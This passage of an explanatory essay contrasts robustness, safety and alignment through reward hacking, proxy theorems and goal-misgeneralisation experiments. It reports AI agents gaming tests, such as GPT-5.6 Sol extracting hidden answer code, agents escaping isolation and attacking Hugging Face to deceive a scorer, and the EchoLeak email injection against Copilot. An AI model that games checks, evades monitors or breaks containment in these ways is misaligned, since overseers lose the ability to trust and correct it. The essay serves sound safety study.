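Khlaaf concludes that alignment shouldn't count as a subset of safety, but her own definitions suggest that it should. She defines a hazard as a condition that can result in harm. A model pursuing something its developers never intended is often such a condition, so finding and correcting the mismatch reduces risk. Khlaaf has shown that alignment isn't enough for safety and that an aligned system still needs a risk assessment, but neither conclusion is a reason to exclude alignment work from safety.

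Her more practical proposal is to state an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in fog. General-purpose models have no such boundary, and she thinks they have too many applications for anyone to feasibly assess their overall safety. People can judge whether a chatbot is safe only after they say what it is for.

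### Four cases

Since stable performance and acceptable risk are different things, a system can have both, either one or neither.

A delivery robot might deliver parcels intact in rain and snow, travel at walking pace and reliably stop for pedestrians in any weather. It is both robust and safe, and some of its robustness contributes directly to its safety. If it failed to notice pedestrians in the rain, it would be unsafe even if it still delivered parcels intact.

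An image generator that undresses people in photographs can be robust and unsafe. If its developer improves it to handle blurred pictures, bad lighting and misspelled requests, it becomes more robust, but more users can harm someone with it. A robust system can also be unsafe when nobody intends harm. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, observe that an agent can be "robustly competent" while pursuing an objective nobody intended.

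A system can be fragile but safe. Suppose a phone app identifies garden birds by their song, and a little wind makes it mistake a wren for a robin. The user writes the wrong name in a notebook, and no further harm follows. Many errors by AI agents are similarly minor, and Rabanser and colleagues contrast "benign formatting errors" with catastrophic actions such as deleting files.

Now suppose the same developer builds an app with the same methods and error rate, but this one identifies edible mushrooms from photographs. Rain darkens the cap of a poisonous mushroom, the app labels it edible, and someone eats it. This app is fragile and unsafe. Its software may be no worse than the bird app's, and the difference in safety comes from what people do with the answers.

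Qi and colleagues describe a real case of fragility with serious consequences: EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. By making a small change to the assistant's input, in the form of a specially written email, an attacker could get it to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The developers have since patched the flaw. An assistant with the same weakness but no access to private files could have exposed far less.

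### Is robustness necessary for safety?

Robustness is not sufficient for safety, since the robust image generator remained unsafe no matter how stable it was. Qi and colleagues say that robustness is "often" necessary, because a system with a safe specification can still fail in operation when its observations are noisy, its tools break or its surroundings change. The bird app is safe without being robust, so the common claim that robustness is always necessary is too strong.

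A simple model of risk shows when robustness matters. For each condition c that a system may meet, let p(c) be the probability of meeting it, q(c) the probability that the system fails there, and s(c) the average loss when it does. The expected loss is then

Σ p(c) × q(c) × s(c),

summed over all conditions. Making a system more robust lowers q(c) in the difficult conditions. But developers can also keep the system out of those conditions, which lowers p(c), or limit the damage it can do, which lowers s(c).

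Suppose that 5% of a robot's deliveries take place in snow, and that the firm and the city will accept an average loss of £1 per delivery from failures in snow. If a failing robot merely stops and waits for someone to collect it, at a cost of £10, it can fail every single time. The expected loss is only 0.05 × 1 × £10 = £0.50. If a failing robot rolls into traffic and the average loss is £10,000, the robot may fail in at most one snowy delivery out of 500, because 0.05 × 0.002 × £10,000 = £1. The acceptable risk is the same in both cases, but the second robot has to be extremely robust to snow and the first needn't be robust to it at all. (An average can hide rare disasters, so a sensible city would also limit the probability of any serious injury.)

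The robot that stops in snow is safe only if its stopping mechanism works in snow, so its safety does require robustness, though in a different component. This is why engineers test fail-safe mechanisms so thoroughly. A defender of the formula could reasonably cite this case, but the formula doesn't hold in general. The bird app is harmless because little depends on its answers, so nothing inside it has to keep working for it to remain harmless. One could stretch "robustness" to include the stability of that arrangement, but then the formula would mean only that whatever keeps the risk low must continue to do so, which is true of anything.

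When a system's safety depends on a particular behaviour, that behaviour must be robust to the conditions the system will meet. If an airport used the bird app to decide when a runway was clear of birds, safety would depend on how well the app worked in wind.

Attackers choose the conditions a model faces, so estimating p(c) from ordinary traffic badly understates the risk. A model might refuse 9,999 out of 10,000 versions of a dangerous request, but a determined user needs to find only the one that works and can then publish it.

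Refusals that users can talk a model out of are therefore a poor safeguard when the model could do serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that in biology and chemistry, AI capabilities relevant to misuse now exceed those of experts with doctorates on some benchmarks, and that developers distribute them with safeguards that "can be consistently circumvented". The bird app's fragility was acceptable because the app had almost no power to harm anyone. But if a model can help with weapons, and its refusals are the only thing stopping a malicious user from getting that help, they have to withstand attack.

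Refusals need not be the only barrier to misuse. Developers can filter weapons-related material out of the training data, so that a successful jailbreak yields less dangerous information. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which makes a dangerous answer harder to act on. The same document recommends work on both, and it treats society's ability to withstand misuse as a separate research area because prevention has shown gaps. With enough of these barriers, a model with weak refusals might still pose an acceptable risk, though someone would have to show that the other barriers work.

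Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, must rely mostly on safeguards other than refusals. Users can retrain such a model until it no longer refuses, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The 2026 consensus is that careful filtering of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

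## How a robust model pursues a badly specified objective

When a user's request is innocent but developers gave the model a flawed objective, making the model more robust can make the outcome worse. Screening DNA orders and filtering training data don't help in this case, because they guard against users who want to do harm.

### From the specified score to the intended one

People usually measure robustness against the specified objective or something close to it, and that objective can differ from the intended one. A model can therefore meet the specified objective reliably while consistently failing to meet the intended one.

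This shows that robust failure is possible, but not how common it is. A proxy might differ from the intended objective only in situations that the model never reaches, in which case the difference does no harm. We can infer something about the intended objective from a good score on the specified one only if we know how far apart the scores on the two objectives can be.

Let S(w) be a model's score on the specified objective in environment w, and let I(w) be its score on the intended objective, on the same scale. Suppose the two scores differ by at most e in every environment under consideration, and the model's worst specified score is c. Then, in every one of those environments,

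I(w) ≥ S(w) − e ≥ c − e.

If a robot scores at least 90 out of 100 on its specified objective in all weather, and that score never exceeds its score on the intended objective by more than 5, its intended score is at least 85. If the gap can reach 90, the guaranteed minimum is 0, which is useless. With no bound on the gap, the specified score guarantees nothing about the intended score.

Work on robustness raises c but doesn't change e, so someone has to establish e separately. This is difficult because the bound e must hold for the behaviour that training eventually finds. Training searches for behaviour with a high specified score, including behaviour that scores highly by mistake. The gap measured on an early, clumsy version of the robot may therefore be much smaller than the gap for the finished one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues more generally that optimising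 for a proxy correlated with the intended behaviour can weaken or break the correlation, especially as the optimisation becomes more powerful.

A small error in the reward can also produce a large failure. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final goal, which gives a large reward, M, but then the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the intermediate goal, where it is M/20.

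Suppose M is 1,000, the intermediate goal is really worth nothing, and an agent pursuing the final goal collects its 1,000 only once every 200 steps, an average of 5 per step. Staying at the intermediate goal earns a proxy reward of 50 per step, so training favours an agent that never moves on. The error of 50 is a twentieth of the final reward, but ten times what the agent could really have earned per step. Here c and e are both 50, so the guaranteed intended score is 0, which is also the actual score.

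### When robustness lowers the value

Suppose the true value of a day's work to the courier firm is the number of parcels delivered minus three times the number broken, but the reward counts only parcels delivered. Two robots have learned to drop boxes from a height, and 40% of their parcels break. They perform identically with clean sensors, but one copes much better when dust gets into the sensors.

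| | Parcels delivered | Parcels broken | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either robot, clean sensors | 100 | 40 | −20 |
| Fragile robot, noisy sensors | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| Robust robot, noisy sensors | 95 | 38 | −19 |

If the firm tolerates a loss of ten parcels a day, the robust robot passes its test and the fragile one fails badly. Yet on a dusty day the robust robot costs the firm about three times as much as the fragile one, because it makes more deliveries and each delivery has an average value of 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2.

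The result depends on the breakage rate. If only 20% of parcels broke, each delivery would be worth 0.4 on average, and on a dusty day the robust robot would produce a value of 38, compared with 12 for the fragile robot. At a breakage rate of one third, the average delivery is worth nothing. Robustness helps below that rate and does harm above it, because it preserves the robot's behavior whether or not that behavior is useful.

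The example also assumes that an undelivered parcel costs the firm nothing. Suppose instead that each of the 100 parcels that fails to arrive costs it u. On a dusty day, the fragile robot's value is then −6 − 70u, and the robust robot's is −19 − 5u. The robust robot is better once u exceeds 0.2, despite its breakages. Fragility therefore helps only when failing to act is less harmful than acting badly, which may be the case for parcels but is unlikely to be for insulin.

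### How specifications go wrong

The box-dropping robot is an invented example of specification gaming, or reward hacking, but real training runs have produced many cases. Baker and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek without penalising them for leaving the play area, and the hiders learned to run away endlessly. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play the table-tennis game Pong with a learned reward, and it hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

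*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty rewards into three types. A misweighted reward includes everything that matters but gets the relative importance wrong, as if the firm penalised a breakage by 1 instead of 3. A reward with an ontological error replaces one measure of a concept with another, such as counting scans instead of deliveries. A reward with an error of scope measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a firm that counted only breakages reported on the doorstep would miss any that customers found when they unwrapped their vases that evening.

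Economists call this difficulty the principal–agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it cannot fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes the close connection. A courier paid per parcel may also start throwing boxes, though he probably knows his employer would object.

### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about proxies that omit something people value. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. Because resources are limited, the attributes cannot all be high at once. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. It changes the world step by step, through feasible states, until it gets as close as possible to the highest proxy score.

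Their first result is that if the state of the world settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. The proxy score would rise, so the world could not yet have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the omitted attributes might never fall below an acceptable level. The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any given level,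 however low. (If the proxy score keeps fluctuating, the theorem guarantees only that utility keeps returning to such levels.) The condition on the set is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

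Suppose revenue and quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7. This uses all the resources, because 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, and utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, utility first rises, to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy score can still go up, so the system continues. If no attribute can fall below zero, it stops with revenue and quality at about 7.1 and the other two at 0. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. A designer who checked only the first half of this process would conclude that the proxy worked well.

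The loss here is modest because the attributes cannot go below zero. The theorem's unlimited loss requires an omitted attribute that can get very much worse, which seems plausible for a community's well-being but less so for the variety of its videos. The theorem also assumes that the proxy leaves out at least one attribute entirely, so it does not cover rewards that include every attribute but weight them wrongly. Finally, it assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that the robot optimises it fully, whereas real training runs end and developers change rewards when they dislike the results.

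The theorem involves no perturbations, but it relates to robustness because it assumes complete optimisation. A fragile robot often gets stuck before it reaches the best proxy score. Making the robot robust lets it reach that score in more conditions, so the theorem applies in those conditions too.

Relaxing the assumptions suggests two remedies. If the robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitably chosen proxy would rise only when utility did, but the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, a person could revise the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes no resources, the proxy contains the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, and the robot moves slowly enough for the person to react. In the content example, revenue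 and quality are the right proxy until all four attributes reach 5, when the person should stop the system. This remedy works only if the system does not obstruct the person's corrections, which is a matter of controllability.

### Experiments with faulty rewards

The theorem describes what happens in the limit. Pan and colleagues tested actual agents as they became more capable. They used four simulated environments, in which agents controlled traffic, set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a diabetic patient or played the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies for these environments, trained agents on each proxy and then scored them on a separate "true" reward. Their main experiment varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

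In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those the fall was abrupt and came with a change in behaviour. One agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Its designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The passengers in those cars were stuck, but the average speed rose because the more numerous cars on the motorway could drive faster. This would have been hard to predict from the smaller networks' behaviour.

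A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward did not prevent reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each agent and found it positive in most cases, including some where reward hacking occurred. The correlation describes how the two scores vary across one agent's runs, and a different agent can score high on the proxy for different reasons. Proxies very highly correlated with the true reward, however, did not lead to hacking.

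The COVID experiment is the closest to the parcel example. Its proxy reward ignored the political cost of restrictions. When Pan and colleagues simulated more testing, which gave the agent less noisy infection numbers, its proxy score hardly changed, but its true reward, which measured what the designers wanted, fell slightly. However, the experiment reduced the noise in the data and did not test the agent's robustness to noise.

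These results show that the mechanism is real, but five out of nine doesn't estimate how often rewards fail in practice, because the researchers chose the faults. Their choice of "true" reward is also debatable. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the treatment cost more, but many patients would disagree. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks generally did better on the true reward as well.

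The work dates from 2022, and its agents were small networks in simulators. Since then, commercial language models have found faults that nobody planted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. It is harder to establish whether larger models game their objectives more often, as they did in many of the 2022 simulations, because developers change the training methods and tests along with the model's size.

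### A test score that depends on how one counts cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often passed by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calls this cheating and detected it more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

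| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The behaviour is the same in every row. Passing the test by any means is close to the specified objective, and solving the task within the rules is the intended one. METR's estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on which of the two it counts. A developer who checked only whether the model passed would judge it far more capable than a developer who also checked how it passed.

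Even the lowest figure could be too high or too low. Any cheating that METR missed would inflate it, while counting every detected cheat as a failure could lower it, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. It also warned that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

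METR also found the result partly reassuring, because such overt cheating suggests that OpenAI could detect more dangerous tendencies too. It would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to hide it, in which case a steady fall in detected cheating would look like an improvement.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with agents that were trying to pass a test. According to METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had given agents cybersecurity tasks that required them to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. By one estimate, 30–40% of the target programs could not be exploited in that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

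OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they found a shortcut for producing the required proof. They had also read the research paper on the benchmark and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the proof. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, which led to the attack that about 700 agents joined. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary that the reason the agents most often gave for the attack in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks. An earlier account, which The Decoder attributes to OpenAI, had described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions.

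On this evidence, the agents persistently pursued a passing score, through obstacles that would have stopped weaker systems. But the case only partly fits the argument about bad specifications, because OpenAI had stated what it wanted by instructing the agents to use only the intended weakness. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents guarded against, and the shortcut would have been enough to pass. The agents were therefore working towards a score that matched neither the instructions nor the actual scorer.

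Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not obviously do this, although some of the agents that volunteered already expected to fail. The investigators also describe the agents as generally inclined to help "peers". One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, but the investigators could not pursue this explanation.

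They also could not establish where the motive came from. A faulty training reward may have taught the agents to pass by any means, or the agents may have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Written reasoning is good evidence of an agent's goal at the time, but it does not necessarily show what made the agent behave that way.

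The evidence also has practical limits. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model behind the incident was an internal research prototype not intended for release, so the findings may not carry over to products. The investigators could not query this model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They had six days on site, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read some 1,300 very long transcripts, though instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. Redwood Research and METR warn that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

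### Is reward hacking itself a failure of robustness?

One could object that these cases of reward hacking are robustness failures in the system that assigns the reward. In many training runs, that system is a second network, called a reward model, which predicts how human raters would score an output. If the main model finds nonsense that the reward model scores highly, the reward model has failed on an unusual input, even if the main model is robust.

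Researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, describe a case of this kind in detail. Many proposals for aligning a powerful model rely on helper models to train or check it. When a helper supplies the reward, training the main model amounts to a search for outputs that the helper scores too highly. An attacker solves the same problem when looking for a change to an image that fools a classifier, and simple algorithms are often enough to find such inputs.

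FAR AI's researchers argue that current helper models, such as reward models, would not withstand pressure from a main model that is rewarded for finding their mistakes. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo. Reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish, which is one reason developers penalise the main model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. FAR AI's researchers judge the risk high when a model learns from a reward model and lower when it imitates human demonstrations, because imitation doesn't reward the model for finding the helper's mistakes.

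Critics reply that the reward model need not withstand every attack. If people keep rating the main model's latest outputs, they will notice the nonsense and correct the reward model before training has gone far, so poor robustness only means that developers have to collect more ratings. This works as long as people can recognise the bad outputs and keep up with them. FAR AI's researchers answer that the number of corrections could become impractically large, and they are more hopeful about methods that tolerate a helper model's mistakes than about making helper models perfectly robust.

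The objection is right about learned rewards, and the bridging condition shows why. The gap e is at most e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is the largest difference between the reward model's score and the raters' score, and e₂ is the largest difference between the raters' score and the intended one. Making the reward model robust reduces e₁, which provides part of the assurance that testing the main model alone cannot.

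*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists proxy gaming under alignment but describes it as a kind of brittleness in objectives. Either label is acceptable, as long as nobody treats the main model's robustness as evidence about the reward model. The box-dropping robot has no reward model to repair. Its scanner counts scans accurately in every condition, but the firm wanted something other than a high scan count.

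Suppose the firm replaces the scanner with a perfectly robust reward model, which predicts customers' ratings of doorstep photographs without error, regardless of the lighting or how the robot tries to fool it. That makes e₁ zero. But customers see only the outside of the box, so they give full marks to an undamaged box with a smashed vase inside. If their ratings can exceed the intended score by up to 40 points, a robot that always scores at least 90 is guaranteed an intended score of only 50. In practice, human raters have approved of a robot that only appeared to grasp an object.

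Better raters would narrow this second gap. They could open the boxes, or use other AI systems to help inspect work they cannot judge alone. But they would still need to decide what counts as good work and whose interests to include, and a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reproduce any omissions.

One could instead define a perfectly robust reward model as one that matches the intended objective in every situation. Then e is zero by definition, but building such a reward model would require solving the specification problem completely. Even then, the main model might learn a different objective, as the robot that delivered to lit porches did despite having a correct reward.

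## How a model learns the wrong goal from a correct reward

The robot that delivered to lit porches had a correct reward, and it still drove, climbed steps and handled parcels well after it began going to the wrong houses. A single robustness score cannot describe this, because only part of what the robot learned carried over to the new streets. *2-D Robustness*, a short 2019 note, proposes two axes instead. Capability robustness is how well a model stays competent under distribution shift, whatever its goal. Goal robustness, which the note labels "alignment", is how well the model keeps pursuing the intended objective under such a shift.

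### Four outcomes

Suppose the firm moves the robot to a town where snow covers the pavements and most people leave their porch lights on. There, the robot may fail to act competently, fail to pursue the intended goal, both, or neither.

| | Goal persists | Goal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Competence persists | Parcels reach the right addresses | Parcels reach the wrong porches, promptly and undamaged |
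| Competence fails | The robot sets off for the right address and gets stuck | The robot sets off for a lit porch and gets stuck |

The note focuses on the difference between a system that breaks and one that competently achieves something else. (Observers may not always be able to tell whether a system has lost its goal or its competence. For example, a robot stuck in a snowdrift may give no clue to where it was going.) The note concludes that more robustness is not always good, because if the goal has changed, people may prefer a system that fails completely to one that stays competent.

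*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) argues that an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent risks only accidents. This understates the danger of incompetence, because a car that stalls on a motorway can kill people, while a robot with a slightly wrong goal may just waste time. But a breakdown is usually easier to notice than a wrong goal, and it does not get worse as the system becomes more skilled.

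### Why a correct reward can leave the goal open

The lit porch was at the right address on every training street, so no reward, however accurate, could have favoured "go to the right address" over "go to the lit porch".

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective during training but not later. They consider both conditions easy to meet, because almost every real problem calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Which objective the agent then learns depends mostly on the built-in biases of the network and its learning algorithm.

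They expect these biases to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended objective or that lead to reward more often. A lit porch, for example, is easier to recognise from the end of the street than a house number. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having children.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) uses a small calculation to show how a bias can decide between goals that earn the same reward. The calculation uses an idealised model, a weighted mixture of several fixed policies. Each policy's weight depends on a score, which training changes at a rate equal to the policy's current weight times the difference between its reward and the mixture's average reward.

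Suppose an untrained robot goes to the lit porch half the time, goes to the right address 30% of the time, and wanders for the remaining 20%. Both delivery policies earn 1 on the training streets and wandering earns 0, so the average is 0.8 and each delivery policy earns 0.2 more than that. The lit-porch policy's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the right-address policy's at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the lit-porch policy pulls further ahead although its reward is no higher. Once the robot stops wandering, the reward does nothing to reverse that lead. Real training also changes the policies themselves, so this example only illustrates how a head start can grow.

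In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem goal-environment ambiguity. Let U be the training objective, Ũ another objective and 𝒮 the set of distributions available for training. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if the two objectives have the same optimal policies on every distribution in 𝒮. Suppose also that, on some distribution outside 𝒮, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad for U. They prove that, in this case, if a training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce one that pursues Ũ in new conditions.

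The lemma assumes a training method that does not favor any agent over others that do equally well in training. Actual learning algorithms do favor some agents over others, so the lemma does not show that the wrong goal is likely. It does show that more reward of the same kind will not guarantee the right goal, so developers who want a guarantee must get it from the algorithm's biases or from different training conditions.

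This also distinguishes the problem from specification gaming, in which the model scores well on a flawed reward. The lit-porch robot would score badly if developers could apply the training reward in its new town.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

A low score in new conditions could also come from a robot that has broken down, so a definition has to exclude that case. Langosco and colleagues do so by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ, meaning the sequence of situations it meets and actions it takes. On one explanation, the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward R. On the other, it comes from a "device" d, a rule that links situations to actions without regard to any goal. Each explanation averages over many candidates:

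p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R), summed over rewards R,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d), summed over devices d.

Here η_agt and η_dev are the probabilities that the researchers assign beforehand to each reward and each device, respectively. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward is low in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its paths. The second condition means that a goal explains the policy's behaviour better than a blind rule does.

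An experiment in a small grid calculated the probability that each policy was an agent. One policy walked to where the goal had been before it was moved, and its probability was 0.9999. Another got stuck when its starting position was changed, and its probability was only 0.07. The method is hard to use on anything large, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable and nobody knows which probabilities to assign to possible goals.

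Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could train one from scratch. They define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when a model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour before any tuning fits some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues define the term only for reinforcement learning, while this definition covers any learning system and also requires that the model could have achieved the intended goal. Suppose the robot moves to a country whose numerals its camera cannot distinguish, and it delivers to lit porches. A goal explains its path well, but it earns little reward, so Langosco and colleagues' definition applies. Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure, unless a little tuning would teach the robot the new numerals.

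The customers lose their parcels either way, but the stricter definition is more useful for repairs. A robot that cannot read numbers needs a better camera or more practice, while one that can read them but follows the lights needs training that separates the two goals. The definition leaves "quickly" somewhat vague, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

### The first experiments

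The first demonstrations date from 2021 and 2022, and most used small networks in simple games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and avoids obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they placed it at random after training, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, though it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further.

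The goal "reach the end wall" could also explain these runs, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Yet the critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The agent's policy and its critic had learned different proxies in the same training.

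In their maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way), so colour mattered more than shape. Nothing in training had determined which feature counted. The choice was a mistake only if the designers had wanted lines, so whether it was wrong depends on intentions that the training reward did not capture.

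In another game, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but earned reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the keys displayed in its own inventory. This failure was fairly mild, since the agent still opened many chests.

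An experiment by Shah and colleagues had a worse outcome and showed both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, earning a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it was often accompanied by an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of competence. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it from penalty to penalty, even though it could observe the rewards it was receiving. An incompetent agent that stood still or moved at random would have done better, usually earning 0 or 1.

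Researchers designed most of these tests to bring out the failure. The tests show that it can happen, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### Language models and training in stages

With deployed language models, it is harder to be sure that the reward was correct. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store, despite training meant to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralisation. If the training data contained mostly innocent questions, the goal "give an informative answer" would fit that data as well as "give an informative answer unless it does harm". But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred informative answers even to harmful questions, in which case the reward itself was wrong.

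Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow domain makes it misaligned in many others, an effect called "emergent misalignment". *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists harmful advice and reward hacking among the kinds of training data that produce it, and groups it with goal misgeneralisation as a form of unintended generalisation. The experiments show that a model can learn something much broader than what it was trained on. The comparison is useful, but training a model on harmful advice does not give it a correct reward, so these experiments do not show that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal.

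The experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues in July 2026 come closer, because their reward was correct. The researchers gave Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, multiple-choice science questions with either label A or label B in front. The same questions appeared under both labels. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The model then behaved like each character about half the time.

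Next, they trained it by reinforcement learning on label A alone, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy under that label rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Under label B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero because the model now almost always answered as Alice. It could still solve the questions, but did so only under label A. The same pattern appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

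The researchers also ran a version in which the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one, and training under one label again lowered accuracy under the other. This is a better example of competence serving an unintended end than refusal, which is not much of a goal and could look like the model has just stopped answering. To give the next letter reliably, a model has to know the right answer.

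A further test used years as the labels. The researchers built characters that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones, then trained the model on questions from 2025 and then 2026. Accuracy improved for each year in turn but stayed at zero for 2027. This result partly follows from the design, since none of the characters answered questions from 2027, but training could have taught the model to ignore the year and did not. A developer who keeps retraining a model on the latest tasks could in principle find that it still fails on the next year's tasks each time. But the researchers put these conditional habits into the model deliberately, and they do not claim that ordinary training creates them.

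Because developers train language models in stages, it also matters whether a goal learned in one stage survives the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents in mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, then trained most of them to reach a new target in a second stage. They then offered every agent choices between two objects, in 276 pairings.

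The agents' choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Shape tended to matter more than colour in these mazes, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found, even though both teams used image-processing networks and the same learning algorithm, so a rule of thumb about which feature a network will prefer is evidently a poor basis for a safety case.

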